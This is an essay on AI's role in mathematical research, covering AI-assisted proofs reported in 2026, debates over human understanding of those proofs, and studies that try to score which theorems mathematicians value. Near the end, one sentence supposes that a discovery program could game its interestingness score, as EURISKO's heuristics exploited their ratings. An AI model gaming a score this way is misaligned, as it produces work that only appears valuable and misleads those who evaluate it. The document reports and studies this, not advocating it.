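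The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a start-up's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture on the third day of a run. Lean has certified this proof too, and Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts have understood it.

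The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect every point in a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, which people had wanted for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quoted on his blog, they call the main ideas "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

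These results were the most prominent of many. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from all fields of mathematics on 6 October. Torres reports that most of the results came from a single prompt.

### One kind of system, many branches of mathematics

This is strong evidence for one part of the compact view. General language models, trained by the methods that also teach them to write software, solved problems in both discrete geometry and quantum computing without a separate module for each field. The unit distance proof even depended on combining two branches of mathematics that few people know equally well.

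Companies choose which successes to announce, so it also matters how often the models fail. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in Alon and colleagues' paper that the disproof doesn't show how often AIs have wrongly claimed to have a proof. The First Proof project provides a fairer sample. Mathematicians from many fields contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. Four AI systems tried them, using models that were public in May 2026, and experts graded the answers. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that at least one system gave an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

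The results are much weaker evidence that a short method could manage without a huge store of knowledge. Thomas Bloom, who wrote about the disproof in the same paper as Wood, lists what a person would have needed to find it:

- time to spend on the problem
- a willingness to try to disprove something Erdős believed
- faith that other number systems were worth exploring
- a good knowledge of the relevant number theory

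If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. A model that has read most of the literature and can keep working on attempts that may lead nowhere easily meets them all. Wood thinks that a suitable group of experts would also have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the AI's proof, but they had no reason to start looking.

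The mathematician Terence Tao notes that the models learned from theories that people had spent centuries building and rebuilding. That is consistent with a short learning rule and a very large amount of learned content. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the content, which the number theorist Peter Sarnak calls the "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would get only an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, with no outside data or theory, and would have to decide whether it is true.

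The statement is short enough to give here. Multiply out

q · (1 − q)²⁴ · (1 − q²)²⁴ · (1 − q³)²⁴ · …

and look at the number in front of qᵖ, where p is a prime. The conjecture is that this number, ignoring its sign, is never more than 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the number is −24 and the limit is about 90. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using some of the deepest geometry of the time. A system that passed the test would have to reinvent something comparable, as AlphaGo Zero reinvented opening sequences. That would be far better evidence for a powerful short method than any of the proofs of 2026.

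### Who chose the questions

People mostly decided what was worth proving. *Calabi-Yau at 50* observes that each result it tabulates "began with mathematicians who cared about the question". OpenAI likewise wrote in May that people choose the problems that matter. Daniel Litt, writing with Alon, says that a mathematician follows personal curiosity to a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

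A clear question with a checkable answer doesn't guarantee a new idea, as a contest over elliptic curves shows. One such curve, y² = x³ − 2, has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Drawing the tangent at that point leads to another solution, this time in fractions, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and repeating the process gives endlessly many more. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to start endless families like this, and this curve has rank 1. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November.

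The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They improved the number they were meant to improve, but whether ranks have an upper limit is still unknown. The unit distance model, by contrast, changed the kind of construction people were using. Both tasks had a success criterion, so the difference must come from the problems or from how the systems searched.

Answering and asking also overlap, because proving a hard theorem requires inventing intermediate statements and deciding which to pursue. Alpöge singles out one of Claude's suggestions, the length of a chain of certain transformations, as enough to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Choosing a good intermediate step takes judgement, and the final theorem eventually shows whether that judgement was right, whereas there is no set point at which the judgement behind a new theory is tested.

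### A proof and an understanding

The Riemann proof is already useful in one way, because many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that condition now holds whether or not anyone can follow the argument. But mathematicians want more than this. In *What Is Good Mathematics?*, Tao (2007) listed over twenty things "good mathematics" can mean, including solving a major problem, building a theory, finding an unexpected connection, explaining something well and having good taste. Tao thought that mathematical quality has many dimensions and no obvious single ranking.

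In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians should aim first to help people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and should judge their success by that rather than by a quota of theorems. He had learned this partly from his own career. Early on, he quickly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other people then left the subject because they thought he was completing it, although plenty remained to be done.

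Tao argues in a 2026 essay that these aims used to go together. Solving a hard problem usually produced a technique, a group of people who knew it and eventually a textbook, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure progress. AI can increase the count without producing the rest. Tao therefore sets out five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can do least to speed up.

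Mathematicians have digested the results of 2026 to very different degrees. The nine mathematicians quickly reduced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture to a few pages and replaced its many primes with one. Bloom asked whether the disproof taught us anything about geometry and answered "a moderated yes", because it shows how much number theory has to offer but brings no new geometric tools. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously.

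An undigested answer may even do harm. In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026) pointed out that solving the main open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations would have little direct use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can and can't do. He saw the problem's value in the methods people might develop while working on it, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it as a source of further advances. OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September.

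Some mathematicians want to reward explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", which shows why someone might think of each step. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, already requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video of an author explaining the work. The committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names. The conference still listed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for earlier meetings.

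These rules require people to show their understanding in person because no program can yet certify it. They also make human understanding part of what counts as success, and whether people understand an explanation depends on what they already know. A good explanation for a specialist may be useless to a student. Tao adds that a very polished proof can be harder to learn from, because it hides which steps the author found difficult.

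### Whether AI can supply new premises

Tsimerman once imagined an oracle that could settle any statement but couldn't make definitions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as predicting, "You immediately ask your oracle a thousand questions." The oracle would transform mathematics, but someone would still have to invent the ideas needed to phrase the questions.

Zahavy (2026) argues that today's models are like this oracle because they have not mastered the abductive leap, the step from what one knows to a new premise that would make sense of it. Deduction works out what follows from premises but doesn't supply them. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) relies on Zahavy here and adds that the year's AI results all pursued a fixed objective within a relatively fixed set of concepts. Choosing which definitions to write down, by contrast, can change the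 concepts.

The unit distance proof fits that description, since every concept in it already existed. The best candidate for a counterexample comes from the history of the Riemann proof. Alpöge's timeline starts with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, named after a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The timeline ends with Alpöge's own result on 16 November. A mathematician therefore built on an AI system's technique within six weeks, although he did so with another AI. OpenAI's October papers also included a proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, which human experts have worked through. One of them called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

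Finding a new technique for an old problem is still some way from creating a new theory that people study for its own sake. None of the year's prominent AI results has led to such a theory, but a few months is very little time for mathematicians to adopt one. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) say that a successful system should, among other things, propose its own definitions and theorems, select a few as discoveries and explain its choice. It should then add these to what it knows and repeat the process, making further discoveries each round. AM attempted a small version of this loop and stalled within hours. The proofs of 2026 don't show how long a modern system would keep the loop going, because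 each run had a question to answer and could stop once it had answered it.

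## Measuring which theorems mathematicians value

A program that invents mathematics has to pick a few discoveries out of everything it can prove. If one fixed formula could make that choice well, usefulness in mathematics would have a short description. Researchers have proposed several formulas and can now test them against the theorems mathematicians chose to keep. Formal libraries record hundreds of thousands of these theorems, with their proofs and the earlier results each proof uses.

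### Mathematics that definitions can shorten

One proposal is that mathematics is valuable when people can compress it. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024) suggests that an AI mathematician should aim for a small collection of theorems from which it can derive many other statements in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it brings many more statements within, for example, ten steps and doesn't make the collection much longer. A clumsy restatement of a known theorem doesn't help, and neither does joining a hundred theorems with "and", because the result is as long as the hundred theorems.

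Under this criterion, a theorem's usefulness depends on which theorems are already in the collection. The rule stays the same and takes the context as an input, as the rule for fitting shoes does. Bengio and Whitammer add that usefulness also depends on what the learner has already learned. They wanted a goal that a machine could pursue without people labelling theorems as interesting. But the goal refers to every provable statement, so nobody can compute it directly. They suggest, as one substitute, measuring how often other proofs use a theorem.

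Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, argue that compressibility separates the mathematics people value from all other valid deductions. People compress mathematics by naming something and then using the name in further definitions. Number notation is an old example. Written as a row of ones, 347 takes 347 marks. With extra symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 14 marks (three hundreds, four tens and seven ones). With five extra symbols, for the powers of ten from 10 to 100,000, every number below a million takes at most 54 marks. Each further symbol makes the range ten times as large and adds at most nine marks.

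This works because rows of ones differ only in length. It also works for several kinds of mark if their order doesn't matter. Strings of letters, where order does matter, are much harder to compress. A two-letter alphabet gives about 10³⁰ strings of length 100. If we add a thousand abbreviations for whichever strings we like, the resulting 1,002 symbols give only about 10²⁷ strings of up to nine symbols, so fewer than one in a thousand of the original strings can become that short. Most strings of 1,000 letters still need more than 100 symbols. A thousand abbreviations can therefore shorten a typical string only about tenfold, while five extra symbols can shorten a row of just under a million ones more than 18,000-fold.

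Mathematicians call both systems monoids, meaning sets of objects with a suitable rule for joining any two of them. A formal proof is a string of symbols whose order matters, so one might expect it to behave like the strings of letters. Aksenov and colleagues found that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, behaves more like the numbers. They compared three quantities for its roughly 460,000 entries:

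- the length of the entry as someone wrote it
- its full length after replacing every name with its definition, again and again, until only Lean's basic terms remain
- its depth, the number of layers of definitions between the entry and those basic terms

The typical written length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 tokens at depths up to about 300, while the full length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms in full. Powers of ten follow a similar pattern if each is defined as ten of the one before, as when a million is defined as ten hundred-thousands. Every definition is equally short, but the full length grows tenfold with each layer. If Mathlib behaved like strings of letters with a modest number of abbreviations, few abbreviations would contain others, and the library would have hardly any layers.

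This is good evidence that people build mathematics in layers, but weaker evidence that compressibility makes mathematics valuable. Let A₁ stand for "0 = 0 and 0 = 0", A₂ for "A₁ and A₁", and so on. Each definition is short, but A₃₀₀ written out in full contains about 2 × 10⁹⁰ copies of "0 = 0". Every statement in the series is true and highly compressible, but worthless. Aksenov and colleagues compared Mathlib with their models, not with a library of theorems that nobody wants, so their data can't show what distinguishes Mathlib from such a library.

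They have a better case that valuable mathematics has to be compressible. Some long logical formulas are false for every combination of true and false values of their variables. For a typical one, computer scientists expect every proof of this to be about as long as a check of all the combinations, and people rarely want such theorems.

### Turning compression into a score

Aksenov and colleagues propose scoring a theorem's interest as

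interest = written length of the proof ÷ written length of the statement

If we score a theorem by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement, a theorem with a 20-token statement and a 2,000-token proof scores 100. Barkeshli and colleagues define a similar ratio using the shortest possible proof, reasoning that it is efficient to quote a simple statement in place of a complicated argument. Nobody can compute the shortest proof over all of mathematics, so in practice this ratio depends on what people know at the time. If someone develops a theory that cuts the 2,000-token proof to 200 tokens, the theorem's score falls to 10.

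The ratio can be a poor measure of how much mathematicians value a theorem. In the 1980s, Pavel Pudlák studied the statement that a formal system contains no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols. He showed that any proof of this statement within the system needs at least on the order of √k symbols. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, the statement is still short, but its proof needs at least around 10⁵⁰ symbols. Aksenov and colleagues admit that few people would find such theorems individually interesting. Gangloff points out the opposite failure with Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which mathematicians value even though its proof takes only a few lines.

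Aksenov and colleagues suggest raising the scores of entries that other high-scoring entries rely on, much as Google's original algorithm ranked web pages. They had not yet compared any of these scores with human judgments. Barkeshli and colleagues think importance could come from the structure of all provable mathematics, from the structure of the part people have developed, or from social and other human causes. They acknowledge that nobody knows what a program for mathematical discovery should maximise.

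### Searching for a program that scores concepts

Another approach is to have a computer search for the formula. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. At each step, the program can make a new definition from old ones, make a conjecture, or use a theorem prover to try to settle a conjecture. It has nine rules for definitions and four for conjectures. One rule, for example, turns "x × z = y" into "there is some z for which x × z = y", which means that x divides y. Another rule can then count the numbers that divide y.

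The program earns a point whenever it produces an item on a list of 180 concepts and statements from an introductory number theory book. Points are rare, so between them the program is guided by a function I(m, S), which scores how interesting a new item m is in the current theory S. The same concept can score high early and low later, for instance once the theory has several other concepts with the same examples.

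EvoAbstract searches for a good function I. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes Python programs to compute the function, and each program guides several 60-second sessions in FERMAT. The model then receives some of the highest-scoring programs and writes variations on them. Every eight rounds, it extracts useful pieces of successful programs and stores them for reuse. Without the stored pieces, EvoAbstract is essentially the same as the earlier method FunSearch.

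These are the average scores when the program starts with basic arithmetic:

| How the program rates new items | Textbook items found |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.44 |
| Equal mix of five measures from HR | 5.93 |
| Best single measure from HR (fewest construction steps) | 8.55 |
| Best of 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote without feedback | 9.45 |
| FunSearch | 22.41 |
| EvoAbstract | 23.98 |

The difference between FunSearch and EvoAbstract is weak evidence that either method is better, because EvoAbstract's results had a standard deviation of 10.5 over only four runs, and FunSearch did better from both of the other starting points that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried. But both methods found more than twice as many items as any of HR's hand-written measures. This shows that a fairly short program that takes the current theory into account can guide a search much better than the rules people had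 written.

The result from Tsoukalas and colleagues doesn't show that a scoring program can recognise valuable new mathematics. The textbook's writers had already decided what was worth including, and a program could get no credit for an idea that wasn't in the book. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used the same list to select the scoring programs and to grade them, so a program may have done well because it suited that list. Even the best average was only 24 items out of 180, or 13 per cent.

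The theories also had problems similar to AM's. Starting from arithmetic, the programs found powers and prime numbers, but by the time they reached the primes, the theory had grown so large that the programs could do little with them. They rarely found the conjectures on the list. Some of the best-scoring programs overrated equality, which is useful at the start, and so filled the theory with redundant or empty statements.

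### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff worked with choices that mathematicians had already made. The data are 237,115 theorems in Mathlib and three records of which ones people singled out:

- The authors of many files list the main results, 3,205 theorems in all.
- Four lists kept alongside the library link to important theorems. They include a well-known list of 100 theorems and the topics of an undergraduate course.
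- Comments in the code call 1,684 theorems by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

The three groups barely overlap. People may single out a theorem for reasons other than interest, such as listing it because it is easy to teach or naming it because a particular person proved it first. But mathematicians made these decisions in the course of their work, before anyone thought of this study.

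Gangloff then took 15 measurements of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the longest chain of earlier results that the theorem rests on. Others cover how widely the proof draws on different subfields and how improbable a language model rates the statement. A theorem's score is a weighted sum,

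I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x)

where the φs are the measurements of theorem x and the ws are weights fitted to the records of what people singled out. Each measurement is a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a proof counts as long only if it is longer than most others in that subfield.

AUROC measures how well the scores match people's choices. It compares each theorem that people singled out with every theorem in the same subfield that they didn't, and gives the share of these pairs in which the singled-out theorem has the higher score. For example, if two singled-out theorems score 9 and 5, and three others in the subfield score 7, 4 and 2, the singled-out theorem has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

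| Basis for the ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 measurements | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 measurements and the rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

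The sum of the 15 measurements does better than any one of them, which fits Tao's view that mathematical quality has many dimensions. But the two single measurements at the top of the table are close to the quantities that Aksenov and colleagues had proposed without testing them against human choices, so their idea evidently accounts for a good part of the sum's performance.

Later use is a surprisingly poor predictor of which theorems mathematicians value. One of Gangloff's measures of use is how much shorter the library becomes when a theorem is proved only once. If 11 proofs use a theorem with a 200-symbol proof and a 20-symbol statement, stating it separately saves 10 × 200 − 20 = 1,980 symbols. This measure is close to what Bengio and Whitammer thought would make a theorem useful. Yet adding all the measures of later use to the other 15 measures changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Mathematicians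 don't seem to single out theorems mainly because other proofs use them.

A score of 0.783 is also less helpful in practice than it sounds, because only about one theorem in 74 is a main result. In a subfield with 10,000 other theorems, about 2,200 would score higher than the average main result, so a program that published every high-scoring theorem would still publish mostly lemmas.

The language model in the table, a 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen, rated each theorem from 0 to 9 without seeing its name. When it also saw the proof, its ratings were about as accurate as the weighted sum, and more accurate on the curated lists. Its advantage on those lists was about the same for undergraduate topics as for famous theorems. Gangloff attributes this advantage to the model's knowledge of which results people teach and survey, something that no measurement of the theorem itself could capture.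 Newer models may do better.

### One set of weights for every subfield

The people who write files, keep lists and name theorems value much the same things. With one shared set of weights, the AUROC for main results was 0.758, against 0.783 with weights fitted to main results alone. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights keep 0.258/0.283, or 91 per cent, of the improvement over guessing. They keep 99 per cent for lists and 98 per cent for names. Under the shared weights, a theorem scores higher if its proof is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several subfields. Theorems that differ from earlier ones also score higher.

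Gangloff's weights predicted a subfield's choices slightly better when fitted to all subfields together than when fitted to that subfield alone. Separate weights could reflect different standards, such as an algebraist prizing a classification and a probabilist a sharp estimate, but they were fitted to fewer theorems, and the subfields did not differ enough to make up for it. The same was true of about 30 subject categories of research papers.

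Individual authors differ in taste, but only slightly. Gangloff looked at which of their own results about 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions to their papers. To measure how each author departed from the average, Gangloff split the author's papers into two halves and fitted separate weights to each. The departures in the two halves correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with at most 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. Taking an author's taste into account raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

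This is the most direct evidence against the idea that each part of mathematics needs its own account of what is worth knowing, but it applies only to what the 15 measurements capture. If probabilists value sharp estimates and no measurement records sharpness, their preference won't show up. Using percentiles also adjusts for differences between subfields from the start. A proof of a given length may be unusually long in one subfield and ordinary in another, and the same weights work for both only because of this adjustment. So context matters, but a simple rule can handle at least part of it.

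The measurements also leave out whether a theorem settled an old problem, which is part of why people value Fermat's Last Theorem. Gangloff suggests adding the number of years the problem had been open. Mathematicians also admire results that connect distant subfields, but adding the distance between subfields did not improve the predictions. That test may be unfair, because frequent use of a connection makes the two subfields look close.

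### Shared taste or shared training

All three records come from trained mathematicians who learned much the same material, so their agreement may come from their education rather than from anything in the theorems. To test this, Gangloff applied Mathlib's weights to Metamath and HOL Light, two libraries that other communities had built on different logical systems. Only five of the measurements were available in all three libraries.

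Mathlib's weights scored 0.769 on Metamath's list of 100 theorems, nearly as high as the 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. Mathlib and Metamath use the same list, so the test is not fully independent. It mainly shows that the weights still work when a different community has written the proofs. On HOL Light's theorems named after people, Mathlib's weights scored 0.749, higher than the 0.715 for HOL Light's own weights.

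The weights failed on results with other kinds of name, which in Metamath are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. Mathlib's weights reached only 0.416 on these, which is worse than guessing, while Metamath's own model, using all the measurements available there, reached 0.691. People probably name such laws because they refer to them constantly, not because the proofs are deep. So even when naming results, people can apply different standards in different cases.

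Gangloff accepts that comparing present-day human mathematicians cannot establish that a standard is objective. That may not matter much for whether taste has a short description, because a taste that everyone acquires in training can still be simple. It would be a bigger problem if taste kept changing, as Kaarel's account of mathematics predicts.

Research papers allow a small test of that prediction. Gangloff fitted weights to predict which results authors state in their introductions, using papers from 2010 to 2018, and then applied the weights to papers from November 2025 to August 2026. The old weights scored 0.587, and new weights fitted to the recent papers scored 0.590. The part of the standard that the measurements capture therefore hardly changed in about a decade. But both scores are close to 0.5, which is chance, so the measurements miss most of what guided the authors. A proof's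 dependencies were among the most informative measurements in Mathlib, but ordinary papers leave many of them unstated.

The weights could also predict which theorems people would add to Mathlib's lists over the following months and years. Later additions typically ranked above 87 to 89 per cent of the theorems not yet listed. Most of these additions were classical results, though, so the weights were predicting what curators would eventually add rather than where research would go.

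### Choosing among close variants

Ranking theorems that people have already written is easier than choosing which new ones to write. Every theorem in Mathlib is there because someone thought it worth stating and proving. A program that generates its own theorems has no such filter, and many of its candidates will be slight variations on one another.

A program that can prove that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers converges could also prove the special case for sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. It could prove the weaker theorem that every bounded increasing sequence has a convergent subsequence, or the more general theorem that a bounded sequence converges if it increases from some point on. The proofs of all these theorems are similar.

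Gangloff had a language model write variants of this sort for 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, and kept only the variants that a theorem prover could prove. With trivial variants removed, the fitted weights ranked the real theorem first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for the language model's ratings and 26 per cent for guessing.

Most of this success came from measuring how predictable the statement was from the text before it in the file. A program exploring new mathematics could not use this measurement, because it relies on text that the file's author wrote to lead up to the real theorem. With trivial variants included and measurements of this kind left out, the weights picked the real theorem in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for guessing.

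Even that gain seems to reflect how the language model wrote each type of variant, rather than why mathematicians prefer the original theorems. Gangloff refitted the weights with one type of variant held back at a time, and left out the counts of a theorem's arguments, which reveal how the model built a variant. The refitted weights' accuracy at picking the real theorem over a variant of the held-back type was 55 per cent for weaker versions, 56 per cent for more general ones and 16 per cent for special cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

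A program designed to maximise the score might also exploit it, as EURISKO's heuristics exploited their ratings. It could search for short statements with needlessly deep proofs, such as statements that 0 = 1 has no short proof.

### Why definitions are harder to judge than theorems

Many of the most important steps in mathematics are definitions, and the compression thesis depends on them because much of the shortening comes from them. Mathlib's files list 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main definitions. Gangloff took the same measurements of definitions as of theorems, treating the kind of object a definition introduces as the statement and its defining expression as the proof. The measurements available in advance reached an AUROC of only 0.609, and the language model's ratings reached 0.549. Weights that worked for theorems reached 0.522, hardly better than guessing.

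Later use was the best guide to which definitions people value, at 0.677, although it added nothing for theorems. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible. Bengio and Whitammer's criterion, under which a result is valuable for how it helps people derive others, therefore seems to describe definitions better than the theorems it was meant for.

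The form of a definition reveals little about its value to mathematicians. "A number with exactly two divisors" and "a number with exactly ten divisors" differ by one word, and a program like AM can produce either as easily as the other. The first defines the primes, on which much of number theory depends. It is more valuable because of the theorems that people proved about primes after the definition was first written down.

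Gangloff also tested whether the form of a definition could predict how widely it would be used later. Gangloff took 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used 10% in a later version. Form did not improve the prediction once it accounted for how much people were already using each definition in 2024.

This is the strongest support in the data for the view that nobody can state the success criterion in advance. A rule that takes the current theory as an input can't help if that theory doesn't yet contain what makes a definition good. But the measurements may be too crude. Mathematicians choose definitions with some success before anyone has used them, so they must be going by something, such as examples they want to cover or a proof they hope to simplify. Gangloff thinks a more systematic search for measurements might find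 part of what guides them.

A program could also work without predicting which definitions will be useful. Gangloff suggests that it should keep a new definition provisionally, use it to state and prove results, and then judge it by how useful it has been. This procedure is short and is roughly what a research community does, but trying out each definition takes work. FERMAT's programs reached the primes and then had no room left to explore them, so a program of this kind would still need some way to choose which definitions to try.
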